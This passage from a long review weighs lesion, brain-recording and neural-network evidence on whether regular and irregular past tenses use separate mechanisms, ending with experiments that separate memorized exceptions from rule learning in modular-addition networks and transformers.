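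Defenders of the dual-route theory also object to the label "meaning". The network has one unit for each word, and nothing marks "cat" as closer to "dog" than to "table", so they argue that these units are a mental dictionary. Their theory predicts that damage to a dictionary will harm irregular verbs. The objection weakens the network as evidence about meaning, but the network still differs from the dual-route theory because its dictionary also helps to produce regular verbs.

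Better evidence about meaning comes from semantic dementia, a disease in which the temporal lobes waste away and patients gradually lose their knowledge of words. In 2001, Karalyn Patterson and colleagues found that these patients had more trouble producing and recognizing irregular past tenses than regular ones. The more word knowledge they had lost, the worse they did on irregular verbs. They still found made-up verbs relatively easy.

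Trouble with irregular verbs and impaired word meaning often occur together, but not always. Michele Miozzo described a patient who had trouble with irregular verbs but understood words normally. Proponents of a single system reply that this patient also had trouble finding words, especially rare ones, as one would expect if damage had cut the connections from meaning to sound and left meaning intact. Other patients have impaired word meaning but no special trouble with irregular verbs. Westermann and Jones (2021), in *Origins of Dissociations in the English Past Tense*, suggest that the two deficits often occur together because both kinds of knowledge are arbitrary. The sound of a word predicts neither its meaning nor an irregular past tense, and the brain may store both kinds of information in nearby areas. This explanation fits the patients with only one deficit better than the claim that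 irregular verbs depend directly on meaning.

### Are regular past tenses harder to say?

If the network can't explain FCL's results, the difficulty of the words might. A regular past tense always adds at least one sound to the verb. "Blinked" has two consonants before its vowel and three after it, while "thought" has one on each side. McClelland and Patterson report that the regular past tenses in Ullman's list ended in 2.0 consonants on average, and the irregular ones in 1.2. Nonfluent patients often have trouble with speech sounds, so they might fail on "blinked" without having lost any rule.

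Bird, Lambon Ralph and colleagues tested this explanation in *Deficits in phonology and past-tense morphology* (2003). They screened 50 nonfluent patients and selected ten who did better on irregular than regular verbs in at least two of three tasks and no worse in the third. All ten also struggled with tests of speech sounds, such as thinking of a rhyme. Bird and colleagues then gave them 34 regular and 34 irregular verbs, matched for frequency, how easily people can picture them, and the sequence of consonants and vowels in the past tense (the same in "dropped" and "slept", for example).

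| Task | Irregular, screening list | Regular, screening list | Irregular, matched list | Regular, matched list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing sentences | 37% | 20% | 26% | 29% |
| Repeating words | 68% | 47% | 65% | 64% |
| Reading aloud | 44% | 24% | 41% | 27% |

The irregular advantage disappeared when patients completed sentences or repeated words. How Bird and colleagues chose the patients could explain some of this. People picked for a large difference on one test will tend to show a smaller one on the next, since luck contributed to the original scores. But this effect would apply to all three tasks, so it is unlikely to have removed a 21-point gap in repetition while leaving most of the gap in reading.

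The effect of regularity on reading may have its own explanation. Some irregular past tenses, such as "ground" and "left", are also other words, some of them easier to picture. Others, such as "split", look the same as the present tense. Patients also mistook regular forms for similar words, reading "flowed" as "flower" and "prayed" as "prayer". When Bird and colleagues accounted for the past tenses that are also other words, the effect of regularity fell to borderline significance.

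Ullman's team already knew about the problem with sounds. They retested four patients with Parkinson's disease on verbs matched for their final consonants, such as "heard" and "stirred", and the patients still got 87% of the irregular verbs right, compared with 70% of the regular ones. Bird and colleagues point out that "stirred" still has an extra consonant at the start. McClelland and Patterson add that Parkinson's patients often distorted made-up verbs, saying "pragged" for "plagged", but put the right ending on 91% of them. That accuracy is hard to explain if the patients' rule for adding the ending was damaged.

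McClelland and Patterson make a similar case about the KE family, some of whose members have an inherited language disorder. Early reports, based on a few words, suggested that the affected members had special difficulty with regular verbs. On a longer and better-controlled list, these members found regular and irregular verbs equally hard.

### Replies and larger groups of patients

Marslen-Wilson and Tyler (2003), in *Capturing underlying differentiation in the human language system*, answered with a task that required no speech. Patients heard two words and decided as quickly as possible whether they were the same. They did worse on pairs like "played" and "play" than on pairs like "trade" and "tray", which differ by the same sound. Their performance was also unrelated to the severity of their problems with speech sounds, which ranged from very mild to severe.

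Bird and colleagues had used a very similar task and found that patients did equally badly on "man" and "manned" and on "men" and "mend". But they measured only accuracy, whereas Tyler's patients differed in speed. A single-system theorist can also accept Tyler's result. If a patient no longer grasps what the past tense means, "press" and "pressed" differ only in sound, while "chess" and "chest" also differ in meaning, so the patient may take longer to tell "press" from "pressed". The patient would then have lost some grammatical knowledge, but not necessarily a separate mechanism for regular verbs.

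*The processing of English regular inflections* (2008) reports an experiment with healthy listeners that counts against the idea that final "t" and "d" are simply hard to hear. These sounds slowed listeners down and caused errors only when they were part of a sound pattern typical of regular endings. However, a network could also learn to treat this pattern differently, because it is common in English.

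Ullman and colleagues' 2005 study has the results most favourable to the dual-route theory. They tested 20 people with aphasia on producing, reading and judging past tenses. In all three tasks, nonfluent patients with frontal damage did worse on regular verbs, and fluent patients with damage further back did worse on irregular ones. The pattern remained when they controlled for frequency, complexity of the sounds and difficulty of articulation. Bird and colleagues, who discussed the study before it was published, noted that only one patient, FCL, did significantly better on irregular verbs when completing sentences from the main list. Several others showed this advantage in reading, which is also the task where it remained after Bird's matching. The case for a lost rule would be stronger if more patients had shown the deficit with regular verbs when they had to form the past tense themselves.

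In *Lesions impairing regular versus irregular past tense production*, Meteyard, Price and colleagues (2013) studied 12 stroke patients. Six did worse on regular verbs when those verbs had more complex sounds, and three did so when the regular and irregular verbs were closely matched. Complexity therefore explains some cases but probably not all. However, patients who had trouble with regular verbs did not consistently have trouble with grammar, though they should have if both problems came from damage to one system of rules.

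Penke and Westermann tested 13 German and 12 Dutch speakers with Broca's aphasia, the typical nonfluent kind, on participles. Most had a selective deficit in irregular forms, and none had one in regular forms. German irregular participles also take an ending, as in "gesungen" ("sung"), so regular ones such as "gekauft" ("bought") are not systematically more complex. One would expect these results if English-speaking patients struggle with the sounds of regular verbs. The results are hard to reconcile with the view that Broca's area applies the regular rule in every language, although Ullman and colleagues cite Japanese patients who had more trouble judging regular word formation.

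### Evidence from brain recordings

Recordings of healthy brains avoid the problem that strokes damage many things at once. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up the brain's response to an error such as "Yesterday I walk over there". *Sensitivity to Inflectional Morphemes in the Absence of Meaning* describes an experiment by Newman and colleagues in which mistakes with regular verbs produced an early negative wave over the left front of the head, and mistakes with irregular verbs did not. Both produced a later positive wave. Since errors in word order can also cause the early wave, Newman's group took it as a sign that the brain uses some of the same processes for regular verbs and syntax. The evidence is suggestive, but the two kinds of mistake also differ in form. "Walk" lacks an ending that the listener expects, while "dig" in place of "dug" has the wrong vowel. Ullman and colleagues also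 acknowledge that some studies of grammatical errors find no early wave, even for types of error that produce it in other studies.

Brain imaging studies have produced conflicting results about where any separation would be. Westermann and Jones review studies in which people formed past tenses silently or aloud. One found more activity in Broca's area for regular verbs, while another found equal activity for both kinds. The anterior cingulate, a region near the midline, was more active for regular verbs in one study and for irregular verbs in two others. The results of an early experiment are hard to interpret because it presented all the regular verbs together, so participants could have prepared to add "-ed" every time.

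The results of scanning studies also depend on which verbs are tested. In one study, irregular verbs such as "slept" and "burnt", which sound like regular past tenses, activated the same frontal areas as regular verbs. In another, no region was more active for regular verbs once the researchers had matched the two types for the complexity of their sounds. Some regions were still more active for irregular verbs, which the researchers attributed to greater demands on attention and memory.

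Even a reliable difference in activity would not show that there are two mechanisms. Westermann and Jones recorded activity in different parts of a network that grows new structure as it learns verbs. Regular and irregular verbs produced different patterns, although the network used one associative mechanism throughout. The differences came from a combination of frequency, resemblance to other verbs and complexity of sound, not from regularity itself. Two teams also found that Broca's area was active for both kinds of verb, but used this finding to support opposite theories. One concluded that the area is involved in inflection. It still argued for two mechanisms because irregular verbs caused more activity overall, which it took as a sign that retrieved forms were blocking the rule. The other team took the activity for irregular verbs as evidence against a rule in Broca's area that serves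 only regular verbs.

### What can be inferred from the lesions

Studies of these patients show that some parts of the brain matter more for irregular verbs than for regular ones. The evidence that other parts matter more for regular verbs is weaker, because it comes from fewer patients and the effect often shrinks when researchers match the regular and irregular verbs on other properties. If patients who seem to lose regular verbs turn out to have trouble with complex sounds, the double dissociation will still be real, but it will be between word knowledge and the processing of speech sounds rather than between memory and a rule.

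A confirmed deficit with regular verbs would also not show whether the damaged region normally adds "-ed" by manipulating symbols or through graded associations. Marslen-Wilson and Tyler argue that frontal and temporal regions differ in function, but they doubt that this difference is strong evidence for symbolic rules.

Errors like "digged" may occur because damage has removed a stored answer and left only the rule's answer. JLU comes close to the ideal case, in which a lesion makes a patient treat irregular verbs as regular but leaves most regular verbs intact. However, uniform damage to a graded system can have much the same effect. To rule this out, researchers need to show that equally severe damage elsewhere does not produce these errors. Nonfluent patients make few of them, which is some evidence that location matters, but no two strokes are equal in size and effect. In a language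 model, researchers can control the size of a lesion and undo it before making another.

Even a perfectly placed lesion could not tell switching from override, since a speaker who had lost "dug" might say "digged" on either hypothesis.

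## How neural networks inflect words they have never seen

For three decades, critics of the single-system account could point to the mistakes of the 1986 network, such as "membled" for "mailed". In 2018, Kirov and Cotterell applied a network design developed for machine translation to the English past tense, and most of Pinker and Prince's complaints about accuracy no longer held. Researchers then debated whether such networks inflect unfamiliar words as people do, and what can be inferred from their answers about how they work internally.

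### Recurrent networks return to the past tense

Kirov and Cotterell's system consists of two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward as they go. The first, the encoder, takes in the sounds of the stem in order. The second, the decoder, then produces the past tense sound by sound, using attention to draw on the encoder's vectors for the stem. This solves the coding problems of the 1986 model, because the encoder represents both the sounds and their order. The decoder can also build any string of sounds, so nobody has to supply candidate answers.

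The researchers used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and set aside a tenth for a final test. Every training verb appeared once in each pass through the data, so token frequency had no effect. The network correctly inflected 97.6% of the irregular verbs it was trained on and 98.9% of the regular verbs it had not seen. The 1986 network had correctly inflected 67% of such unseen verbs, by Pinker and Prince's count.

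The new network got only five of the unseen irregular verbs right. Three, "retold", "partook" and "withdrew", are compounds of verbs it saw in training, while "slung" resembles "clung" and "forsook" resembles "took". The network gave the others regular endings, as in "throwed". This is what a person would do with an unfamiliar verb, since nothing about the sound of "throw" shows that its past tense is "threw". The network never produced blends such as "ated".

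Kirov and Cotterell also kept the mix of verbs constant throughout training, which avoids Pinker and Prince's objection to the sudden arrival of regular verbs in the 1986 model's training. Their network didn't go through a general phase of errors like "goed", but its output for individual verbs wavered. It produced "clinged" after five passes through the data, "clung" after 11 and "clinged" again after 14, and it took about 40 passes to settle on "clung". Some researchers have reported similar wavering in children.

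A few of the old objections remain. The network works from sound alone, so it can't give "write" and "right" different past tenses. It could probably also learn to reverse words. Its success shows that a network without built-in rules can learn the English past tense, but not that it does so with a single mechanism. Kirov and Cotterell admit that two separable paths might have formed inside the network during training.

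### Do the networks agree with people?

Kirov and Cotterell tested their network on made-up verbs from a study by Albright and Hayes, in which people had given verbs like "rife" past tenses like "rifed" or "rofe". They used a rank correlation to compare the probability the network gave each form with the share of people who produced it. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The network scored 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. A program by Albright and Hayes that learns explicit rules scored 0.35 and 0.36.

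These figures came from a single trained network. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained 20 copies with different random starting weights, each on one of two similar verb lists. All 20 learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but their correlations with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's result was at the high end.

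People differ from each other too, so it might be fairer to treat each network as one participant. Corkery and colleagues did this by training 50 networks and pooling 100 answers per verb from each. The correlation with the human data was 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. The older rule learner fitted people best in six of eight comparisons, which covered both kinds of form, two kinds of human data and two measures of correlation. The pooled networks gave irregular answers too often, and their irregular answers differed from people's. For example, they gave "chound" as the past tense of "chind", which people most often left unchanged.

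The correlations were higher early in training, averaging 0.47 and 0.50 after ten passes through the data, but at that point the networks got only 6.5% of real irregular verbs right. People know that the past tense of "go" is "went" and are still flexible about a made-up verb like "rife", whereas these networks lost flexibility as they learned the exceptions. The cause may simply be the training, which gives one correct answer per verb and so rewards confident predictions. Someone who favours two routes might instead say that a single set of weights can't both store exceptions and stay flexible about new verbs.

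Corkery and colleagues also plotted the encoder's vectors for real and made-up verbs. The verbs clustered by their final sounds. "Spling" was near irregular verbs, and the network gave it the past tense "splung". "Stip" was surrounded by regular verbs such as "strip" and "grip", but the network still produced "stup". The plots did not make clear how the network chose between regular and irregular forms.

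Transformers do somewhat better. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (Wiemerslage, Dudy and Kann, 2022) found a correlation of 0.58 between a transformer's probabilities and people's ratings, for both regular and irregular forms. The rule learner scored 0.50 on regular forms and 0.49 on irregular ones. But the networks that were more accurate on real words were not consistently more like people on made-up words. The transformer also formed German plurals differently from German speakers, though it differed less than an earlier recurrent network had.

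### Type and token frequency in transformers

According to the dual-route theory, a rule should get stronger as more verbs follow it, while memory for an irregular form should depend on how often that form occurs. Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, tested small transformers for these two effects. In one experiment, they always trained the models on 129 irregular verbs and varied the number of regular ones. As that number rose from 48 to 283, the basic model's accuracy rose from 58.7% to 77.0% on unseen regular verbs and fell from 32.0% to 21.0% on unseen irregular ones.

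In another comparison, Ma and Gao repeated each irregular verb as often as it occurs in ordinary English and kept one copy of each regular verb. Accuracy on unseen irregular verbs rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, and accuracy on regular verbs hardly changed. To test the effect of type frequency (the number of different verbs of each kind), they changed how they classified 32 verbs that have both a regular and an irregular past tense, such as "knit". Counting these verbs as regular raised accuracy on regular verbs by 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 2.0 across models, and barely changed accuracy on irregular verbs. Ma and Gao conclude that the models have "some degree of symbolic learning", and more of it for regular verbs.

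This is weak evidence for a rule. The effect of type frequency in the second comparison is small next to the variation between models. The effect of token frequency also differs from the one in the human debate. The irregular test verbs never appeared in training, so repetition can't have strengthened the models' memory of them. Repetition did raise the share of irregular verbs in the training examples from 4% to 92%, and a graded system would also produce more irregular forms after that change.

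Ma and Gao trained some of the models to output the label "regular" or "irregular" before the past tense, which builds a form of switching into the task. Outputting the label did not improve the standard transformers' accuracy on unseen irregular verbs. When Ma and Gao supplied the correct label themselves, accuracy on these verbs rose sharply, from 10% to 54% in one model. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in recognizing that a verb was irregular. The experiment doesn't show that a model trained without labels would decide whether a verb is regular before choosing a form.

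A more recent study concerns an irregular pattern that several hundred Spanish verbs share, for no obvious reason of sound or meaning. The verb "poner" ("to put"), for example, has the stem "pon-" in "pones" ("you put") but "pong-" in "pongo" ("I put"). "Pong-" also appears throughout the present subjunctive, which Spanish uses for wishes and doubts, among other things. Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, trained five kinds of transformer on sets of verbs in which 10%, 50% or 90% had this pattern.

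When 90% of the verbs were irregular, the transformers got 88–90% of irregular forms right but only 24–29% of regular ones. So the regular pattern didn't act as a default when few verbs followed it. This evidence isn't decisive, because the models had only about two dozen regular verbs to learn from in that condition.

The researchers also gave the models made-up verbs from an earlier experiment with 107 Spanish speakers, who had seen two forms of each verb and produced a third. The speakers gave the expected stem more often in the "I" form (37%) than in the subjunctive (27–29%). With the most realistic training mixture, three of the transformers gave it more often in the subjunctive (79–88%) than in the "I" form (0–4%). The other two showed no preference. Some of this difference may be due to the made-up verbs, whose stems alternate in ways that don't occur in Spanish, such as "bus-" and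 "but-".

### A rule learner and an exemplar model of GPT-J

These networks all learned from lists of words, whereas a language model learns from running text, in which some words are thousands of times more common than others. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They chose it because its training text, the Pile, is public, so they could fit two theories of word formation to the words in that text and see which better predicted what GPT-J did with new words.

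One study looked at nouns that English forms from adjectives with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity", as in "availability", and those in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" are much less predictable. The Pile contains 4,508 different nouns formed from "-ive" adjectives with "-ity" and 2,438 with "-ness". This variation helps distinguish rules from analogy, since both make the same prediction when a pattern is completely regular.

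The first theory is the rule learner of Albright and Hayes. It starts with narrow rules taken from individual pairs of words and merges those that share features into increasingly general rules. It scores each rule by how often the rule gives the correct result. For a new adjective, it applies the highest-scoring rule that fits.

The second theory is an exemplar model, which forms no rules at all. It stores every pair of words, compares a new adjective with all the stored adjectives, and adds up the similarities separately for each ending:

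support for "-ness" = sum of (similarity to the new adjective × weight) over all stored adjectives that take "-ness"

It does the same for "-ity" and chooses the ending with more support. The type-based version gives every stored pair a weight of 1, while the token-based version gives a word that occurs 500 times a weight of 500. The rule learner also has both versions.

Hofmann and colleagues invented 200 adjectives, such as "tegornable" and "friquish", 50 for each of four endings. They checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns derived from them occurred in the Pile. They then gave GPT-J each adjective in 12 prompts and took the noun with the higher probability as its answer. The table shows how often each theory's prediction matched GPT-J's answer.

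| Ending of adjective | Rule learner, types | Rule learner, tokens | Exemplar model, types | Exemplar model, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "-able" | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| "-ish" | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| "-ive" | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| "-ous" | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The theories do equally well on the two regular endings because both always predict "-ity" after "-able" and "-ness" after "-ish". On the other two endings, the token-based exemplar model matches GPT-J best. The invented adjective "pepulative" shows why the predictions differ. The rule learner predicts "pepulativity" because its best rule for words in "-tive" adds "-ity". The type-based exemplar model makes the same prediction because most similar words take "-ity". Adjectives in "-lative" have 88 nouns in "-ity" and 27 in "-ness". But some of the closest neighbours have very common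 nouns in "-ness". "Manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, while "manipulativity" occurs only 26 times. The token-based exemplar model therefore predicts "pepulativeness", as does GPT-J.

The token-based exemplar model's advantage is small, about two adjectives out of 50 for "-ous" and about one for "-ive", where its difference from the token-based rule learner is not statistically significant. Because GPT-J chooses between only two nouns for each adjective, guessing would match its choice about half the time, so even the best theory leaves much of its behaviour unexplained. The type-based exemplar model does worse than both rule learners on "-ive" and "-ous". The evidence therefore favours combining stored examples with token frequency, rather than exemplar models in general. A rule learner that used token frequency differently might do as well.

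### Frequency effects in regular nouns

The test with invented adjectives leaves open a mixed account, in which GPT-J uses a rule for "-ish" and analogy for "-ous". To test this, Hofmann and colleagues turned to real words and asked whether the frequency of a regular noun affects how strongly GPT-J favours it. They selected adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two nouns, and measured GPT-J's confidence as

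confidence = log(probability of the attested noun) − log(probability of the unattested noun)

GPT-J was more confident about nouns in "-ishness" that occur more than 100 times in the Pile than about those that occur at most ten times. This was true of all ten adjective endings the researchers examined and of all 12 prompts. If GPT-J built these nouns by rule, it would not need to store them individually, and it should be equally confident about rare and common ones. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J stores information about all these nouns and handles none of the endings by rule.

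The first conclusion is well supported. Across almost 49,000 adjectives, GPT-J gave the higher probability to the noun that is more common in the Pile 89.5% of the time. It did so for 84.2% of adjectives in "-ive", where the ending is a poor guide. But GPT-J could store a noun and also have a rule for it, as Pinker and his colleagues accept that people can. Its training also directly rewards it for giving common words a higher probability. The result therefore counts against a route that builds regular nouns by rule alone, but it is compatible with a rule working alongside stored forms.

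Hofmann and colleagues also found that frequency made a smaller relative difference for endings such as "-less", which almost always take "-ness", than for endings where "-ity" and "-ness" compete. The degree of competition accounted for 75% of the variance in the size of the frequency effect. They argue that an analogical system should produce this gradual change, because similar words that take the other ending compete with a weakly remembered form.

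Part of this pattern may come from measuring the effect of frequency as a percentage increase in confidence. If high frequency always added 2 to the confidence score, that would be a 50% increase for endings where rare nouns score 4, but only a 20% increase where they score 10. The effect would then look smaller for the more regular endings even though frequency added the same amount everywhere. A system that combined stored nouns with rules of varying strength could also rely more on memory where its rules were less certain.

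All of this evidence comes from GPT-J's outputs, since Hofmann and colleagues did not change anything inside the model. They write in their abstract that the findings "refute" the idea that GPT-J's behaviour on these nouns involves rules. A safer conclusion is that the rule-based models they tested fit that behaviour less well than one exemplar model on unpredictable endings, and that GPT-J is unlikely to form regular nouns by rules alone.

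### People, GPT-4 and newer models

GPT-J's choices also differed from people's. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 English speakers to choose between the two nouns for each invented adjective. The type-based exemplar model matched the majority choice for 76% of the adjectives in "-ive" and 64% of those in "-ous", while GPT-J matched it for 63% and 50%. GPT-4, a newer and much more capable model, matched it for only 44% and 40%. The researchers infer that people generalize from the number of different words that follow a pattern, and that language models give too much weight to how often individual words occur.

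The comparison is less reliable for these two endings than it looks from the percentages, because the participants hardly agreed with each other. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.10 for "-ive" and 0.05 for "-ous". The researchers also have evidence from ratings of real words. People find rare words with recognizable parts, such as "precancellation", more familiar than other rare words, apparently because they recognize the parts. GPT-J gave such words a slightly lower probability than other rare words.

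Hofmann and colleagues published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2025. GPT-J dates from 2021 and is far weaker than current models, and nobody appears to have repeated the "-ity" and "-ness" experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work concerns sentence structure. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash both sorted invented verbs into the right grammatical class every time. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports that people readily extended a new word from active to passive sentences, whereas language models were consistently less accurate in the passive. Some differences from human generalization therefore remain, but neither study tests whether newer models still rely on token frequency when they form nouns.

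### A verb circuit in GPT-2

Researchers have to intervene in a model to find out whether regular and irregular forms depend on different components. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) is the closest attempt. It studies GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. In the simplest task, the model has to favour "walks" over "walk" after "Alice". Africa ranked the heads by how much each one affected this choice, then built a circuit by adding heads that improved its accuracy. He tested a circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with output recorded on other prompts.

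A circuit of 12 heads was right 65% of the time on the simplest task, compared with 70% for the whole model. For other kinds of prompt, Africa added heads to this circuit until its accuracy stopped improving. The past-tense circuit had 55 heads and was right 63% of the time, compared with 86% for the whole model. The circuit for irregular verbs had 97 heads, two thirds of the total, and was right 82% of the time, compared with 93% for the whole model. Africa suggests that irregular verbs need so many heads because the model has to memorize them.

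The numbers don't establish this. Africa's example of an irregular verb is the choice between "eats" and "eat", but "eats" is regular, and only the past tense, "ate", is irregular. The task mainly tests agreement with the subject, so a model could do well without retrieving any irregular past tense. The size of a circuit also depends on where the search stops. For plural subjects, the search stopped at 23 heads with 53% accuracy, although the whole model scored 88%, so a small circuit doesn't necessarily mean that the task is easy.

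Even a reliable difference in circuit size would not show that irregular verbs take a separate route. The circuit for irregular verbs contains the basic circuit, and Africa did not test whether removing the additional heads makes the model worse at inflecting irregular verbs but not regular ones. He also left out the MLP layers, which may store much of the model's information about particular words.

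Other causal studies address the question less directly. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses interventions to study grammatical concepts that models share across languages. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) removes Japanese irregular verbs from the training data, not parts of the trained network. No published experiment appears to have found a part of a pretrained language model whose removal makes the model produce "goed" instead of "went" but still produce "walked".

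## Networks trained on a rule with wrong answers mixed in

The search is hard in a pretrained model partly because nobody can be sure which answers the model has memorized. GPT-2's training data probably contained "walks" many times, so the model may recall that form even if it could also build it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small networks from scratch on sums, most of them correct and some deliberately wrong. The wrong answers are chosen at random, so no rule predicts them, and a network that reproduces one must have memorized it. Researchers then test the network on sums left out of training to see whether it has also learned the rule. Each wrong answer replaces a correct one, which makes it an exception like "went", so researchers know exactly which regular answer to look for inside the network.

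### Pruning the neurons that memorize

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 60 + 50 = 13. In the main experiment, they trained a network on half of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers and gave 35% of those pairs a random answer.

The network has one layer of 500 neurons between its input and its output. Each neuron has three lists of 97 weights, one each for the first number, the second number and the possible answers. For 60 + 50, a neuron takes its weight for 60 from the first list and its weight for 50 from the second, adds them and squares the total. It multiplies the result by each weight in the third list and adds each product to the score of the corresponding answer. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

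This task has a known solution in which every list of weights is a wave. The wave rises and falls k times between 0 and 96, and k differs between neurons. Squaring the sum of two waves produces their product, which contains a wave in a + b. When the network adds up its neurons, the unwanted terms cancel, and the score of a candidate answer q is roughly

score of q = average over k of cos(2πk(a + b − q)/97)

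If q is the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. For any other q, positive and negative cosines cancel.

Random answers don't follow any wave. Doshi and colleagues therefore guessed that neurons with wave-like weights apply the rule and that the others memorize. To measure how wave-like a list of weights is, they used a Fourier transform, which rewrites the list as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each frequency. They then calculated the inverse participation ratio:

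IPR = (sum of strengths to the fourth power) / (sum of squared strengths)²

The ratio is high when one frequency dominates and falls to 1/97 when all are equally strong. A neuron's score is the average over its three lists.

Without any penalty on large weights, the network answered nearly all new sums correctly and also reproduced nearly all the wrong answers from training. Its neurons fell into two groups, one with high scores for how wave-like they were and one with low scores. Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time. When they removed the least wave-like neurons first, the network stopped giving the wrong answers but still did well on new sums and on the correct sums from training. When they removed the most wave-like neurons first, it failed on new sums but still gave the memorized wrong answers.

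This is a much cleaner double dissociation than the contrast between FCL and JLU, because each lesion largely spares one ability. As the wave-like neurons disappeared, the network lost the correct training sums before the wrong answers, although it had trained on both equally often. It seems to have relied on the rule for sums that follow it and on memory for the rest, much as the dual-route theory proposes for verbs.

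The separation isn't perfect, because the less wave-like neurons also help cancel the unwanted terms in the wave solution. Removing them barely affects which answer scores highest on new sums, but it changes the margins between the scores.

When the network gets a sum whose wrong answer it has memorized, its scores have two peaks, one at the wrong answer and a lower one at the correct answer. This is evidence against switching, since a network that bypassed the rule wouldn't be expected to favour the correct answer. It doesn't quite fit override either, because with only one layer of neurons, nothing can replace the rule's answer late in processing. Both groups of neurons contribute to the scores at once, and the network gives the answer with the highest total.

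Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, changes the balance between the peaks. With a moderate penalty, the peaks are about equally high, and the network memorizes only some of the wrong answers. With a stronger penalty, nearly all the neurons are wave-like, and the network gives the correct answer even to sums that it saw only with a wrong answer. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output, can have a similar effect, but the memorizing neurons remain and the network reduces their output.

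### Separating frequencies instead of neurons

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, made the task much harder by giving up to 80% of the training sums a wrong answer. They trained networks on addition modulo 113, using half of the 12,769 possible pairs. The neurons applied ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, whereas Doshi's main experiment used squaring. With this many wrong answers, the networks reproduced their training data but did badly on new sums, so they seemed not to have learned addition at all.

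Liu and Lu suspected that the rule was present but drowned out. They tested this with a filter, which they applied to each neuron of the finished network without any further training:

1. Take the neuron's list of weights for the possible answers and find its strongest frequency.
2. Keep that frequency in this list and set all the others to zero.
3. Keep the same frequency in the two lists for the input numbers, whether or not it is the strongest there.
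4. Turn the three filtered lists back into ordinary weights.

They built one network from the filtered neurons and another from everything the filter had removed. The filtered network answered new sums almost perfectly, even when 80% of the training answers had been wrong. The other network still reproduced many of the wrong training answers and did poorly on new sums.

A filter designed around the known solution might add the rule to a network that hadn't learned it. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, tested a similar procedure for this problem. He trained ReLU networks on addition modulo 97 with 30% wrong answers, and they got only 0.40% of new sums right, less than guessing would get. He then read off each neuron's main frequency and the position of its waves, and rebuilt the networks from ideal waves with those values. The rebuilt networks scored 95.8%.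 He also applied the procedure to random weights and concluded that it was not the source of the accuracy. In the trained networks, the position of each neuron's output wave was also close to the sum of the positions of its two input waves, as the known solution requires.

These results show that the weights contain the rule, but not that the rule influences what the unfiltered network does. Probes have the same limitation. Liu and Lu point out that the outputs of their two networks don't add up to the output of the original, even though the weights do. Suppose the rule part of a neuron's input is 2 and the memory part is −3. In the two separate networks, ReLU turns these into 2 and 0. In the original network, they add up to −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the rule part has no effect on the neuron's output.

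Liu and Lu also tried to separate the two abilities by choosing whole neurons. They ranked neurons by the inverse participation ratio, or by a measure of how much each could contribute to an answer, and kept the top-ranked set that did best on a separate group of sums. This improved accuracy on new sums, mainly when few training answers were wrong, but by much less than the filter did. Filtering only the chosen neurons was also worse than filtering the whole network, so neurons outside the chosen set must have held part of the rule.

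This need not contradict Doshi's result, because the conditions differ. Doshi's network had fewer wrong answers to memorize and already did well on new sums, so pruning only had to remove the memories without harming the rule. Liu and Lu had to recover a rule that barely showed in the output, which required the parts of it spread over many neurons.

How separable two routes are can thus depend on how the weights are described. Researchers who ablated only whole neurons in Liu and Lu's networks would have found a weak separation, but a description in terms of frequencies reveals a strong one. The three-number example from Pythia-70m showed the same for directions in a vector. Liu and Lu knew to look for frequencies because mathematicians had already solved modular addition, but nobody has a comparable solution for the English past tense, so it is harder to know what to look for there.

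The filter also worked on a transformer, though not as well. Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the final layer, which converts the model's last vector into scores for the answers. The share of wrong answers that the model reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%, and its accuracy on new sums rose from 76.8% to 87.8%. Accuracy on the correct training sums hardly changed.

### Following a memorized answer through the layers

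In a transformer with several layers, researchers can check at which layer each answer appears. Du and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 ordinary sums of numbers between 1000 and 4999, and 5% of the sums had wrong answers. Each wrong answer differed from the correct total in every digit, so partial addition would not help the model reproduce it. At the end of training, the model gave nearly all of these wrong answers and got nearly all new sums right.

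Du and colleagues focused on the first digit of the answer, which largely determines the rest. When they gave the model the correct first digit for a memorized sum, it usually completed the correct total, although it had never seen that total in training.

The researchers used the logit lens to see what the model would have answered at each layer. This method compares the residual stream after a given layer directly with the vocabulary, which the model normally does only after the last layer. It requires no training, unlike a probe, which could learn which first digits usually go together and get the right answer about half the time from that alone.

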